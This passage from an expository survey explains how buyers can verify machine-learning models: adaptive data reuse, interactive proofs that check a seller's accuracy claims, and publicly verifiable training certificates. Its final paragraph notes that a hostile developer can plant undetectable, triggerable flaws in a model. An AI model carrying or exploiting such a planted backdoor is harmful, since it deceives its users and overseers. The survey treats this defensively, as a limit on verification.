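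*Guilt Free Data Reuse*, an overview by Dwork and colleagues, compares how much data each approach needs. The number of data points needed grows only with log m if the m questions are fixed in advance. It grows in proportion to m if each question may depend on earlier answers and the data holder returns exact averages. Adding suitable noise to every answer reduces this to roughly √m. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical algorithm can do much better for arbitrary questions.

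Thresholdout avoids this limit because it answers a narrower kind of question. The number it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the developer's results do not overfit too often. These results give only growth rates, and the constants matter for a test set of 10,000 images. A developer with a smaller test set may be better off collecting new data.

### When the buyer does not trust the developer

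The developer discussed so far is honest but may have fooled themselves. A buyer also has to consider a seller who exaggerates. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of a seller who claims to have collected plenty of good data and trained a good model on it. The buyer can check a claim of 80% accuracy to within two percentage points using about 5,000 fresh labelled examples, but those examples do not show whether a better-trained model of the same kind would have reached 95%.

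Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, ask when a buyer can check such a claim with less data than it would take to train the model. Let L(h) be the error rate of the seller's model h on the buyer's kind of data, and let L(H) be the lowest error rate of any model in an agreed class H. The buyer wants to know whether

L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε,

where ε is a small tolerance, unrelated to the size of an input change. The seller proposes a model, and the two may then exchange messages. An honest seller must be able to convince the buyer with high probability. A dishonest seller must have only a small chance of getting a bad model accepted, even with unlimited computing power.

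Cryptographic methods can prove that a seller ran the agreed training program, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that correct training can still produce a bad model, whether the training data was poor or good. The seller therefore has to prove something about the model itself.

Checking the seller's model is easy if the buyer knows that some model in the class makes no errors. The buyer then only has to check that the error rate of the seller's model is close to zero. The number of examples needed for this check does not depend on the complexity of the class, whereas the number needed for learning grows with the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension d.

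If even the best model makes errors, the seller has to show that no model in the class could do much better. Suppose that the class contains all rules of the form "a machine is faulty if its temperature exceeds t". The seller offers t = 60 degrees, which is wrong for 20% of machines, and makes two claims:

- 10% of all machines are faulty but cooler than 60 degrees.
- 10% are in good order but warmer than 60 degrees.

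A rule that recognises any of the cool faulty machines must have a threshold below 60 degrees, so it wrongly reports every warm machine in the second group. Every rule therefore misclassifies at least 10% of machines, and the seller's error rate is at most twice the best possible. The buyer can check both percentages on a modest sample without searching for the best threshold.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to models with d separate thresholds, where the seller makes d pairs of claims. The buyer checks all of them together with a statistical test of whether data follow a stated distribution. The test takes roughly √d examples, while learning takes roughly d, even if the learner is also allowed twice the best error rate. For d = 10,000, that is roughly 100 examples compared with 10,000, leaving out factors that depend on the required accuracy.

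Checking can also work when the buyer has only random labelled examples, which are easier to get than labels for chosen inputs. For a broad class of functions with yes-or-no inputs, which includes decision trees, one known learning method needs labels for inputs that the learner chooses. The buyer runs this method and asks the seller for those labels, mixing in some inputs whose labels the buyer already knows from the random examples. The seller cannot tell which inputs these are, so the buyer is likely to catch systematic lying.

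Checking a model sometimes takes about as much data as learning one. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class of models for which both take d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. In the hard case, the correct label is always "yes", but every model in the class answers "no" on exactly half of the possible inputs. The best model is the one whose "no" half occurs least often. To recognise it, the buyer has to learn so much about how often each input occurs that the seller's help does not reduce the data needed.

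### Certificates that any user can check

*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) extends these results by developing general tools and applying them to more classes of functions with yes-or-no inputs. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that checking a model in this way is closely related to a form of testing whether data follow a stated distribution.

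*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) removes the need for the buyer and seller to interact. Its method covers learning algorithms that query the data for a series of averages, where each query may depend on earlier answers. Gradient descent is an example, because each step queries the average gradient of the loss. The seller publishes the model and all the answers the algorithm received. A buyer reruns the algorithm with these answers to recover every query, then checks all the answers on a fresh sample.

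This saves data because fixed questions take less data to answer than adaptive ones. The seller had to answer k questions that arose one after another, and the best methods for this need an amount of data that grows roughly with √k. The certificate fixes all the questions before the buyer draws a sample, so the amount the buyer needs grows only with log k. For a million questions, √k is 1,000 and the natural logarithm of k is about 14.

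The buyer's data do not have to resemble the seller's. The buyer rejects the certificate if the published answers are wrong for the buyer's data; otherwise, the model is as good for those data as one the buyer could have obtained by running the algorithm. But rerunning the algorithm takes about as much computing as the original run, which would be a serious obstacle for a large network. The value of the certificate also depends on the algorithm's goal. If gradient descent minimised a poor proxy, an accepted certificate shows only that it did so properly on the buyer's kind of data.

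All these methods require the buyer's sample to be independent of the seller. If the seller knows the test data in advance, the model can memorise the answers. *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2020), which certifies a model's fairness, therefore treats test data that only the tester holds separately from test data that the model's creator already knows. It also describes a cryptographic method for running the test without either side revealing sensitive data.

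Fresh data do not protect a buyer from every kind of dishonesty, because under standard cryptographic assumptions a developer can plant some flaws that no practical inspection or testing of the finished model can find. Checks made only after training therefore cannot show that a model from a hostile supplier is free of planted flaws. A sound robustness proof still holds in the region it covers, but someone who knows of a planted flaw may be able to trigger it with an input outside all the certified regions. A buyer who needs protection against this has to control the training, including the data, program and random numbers, or have someone trustworthy supervise it.
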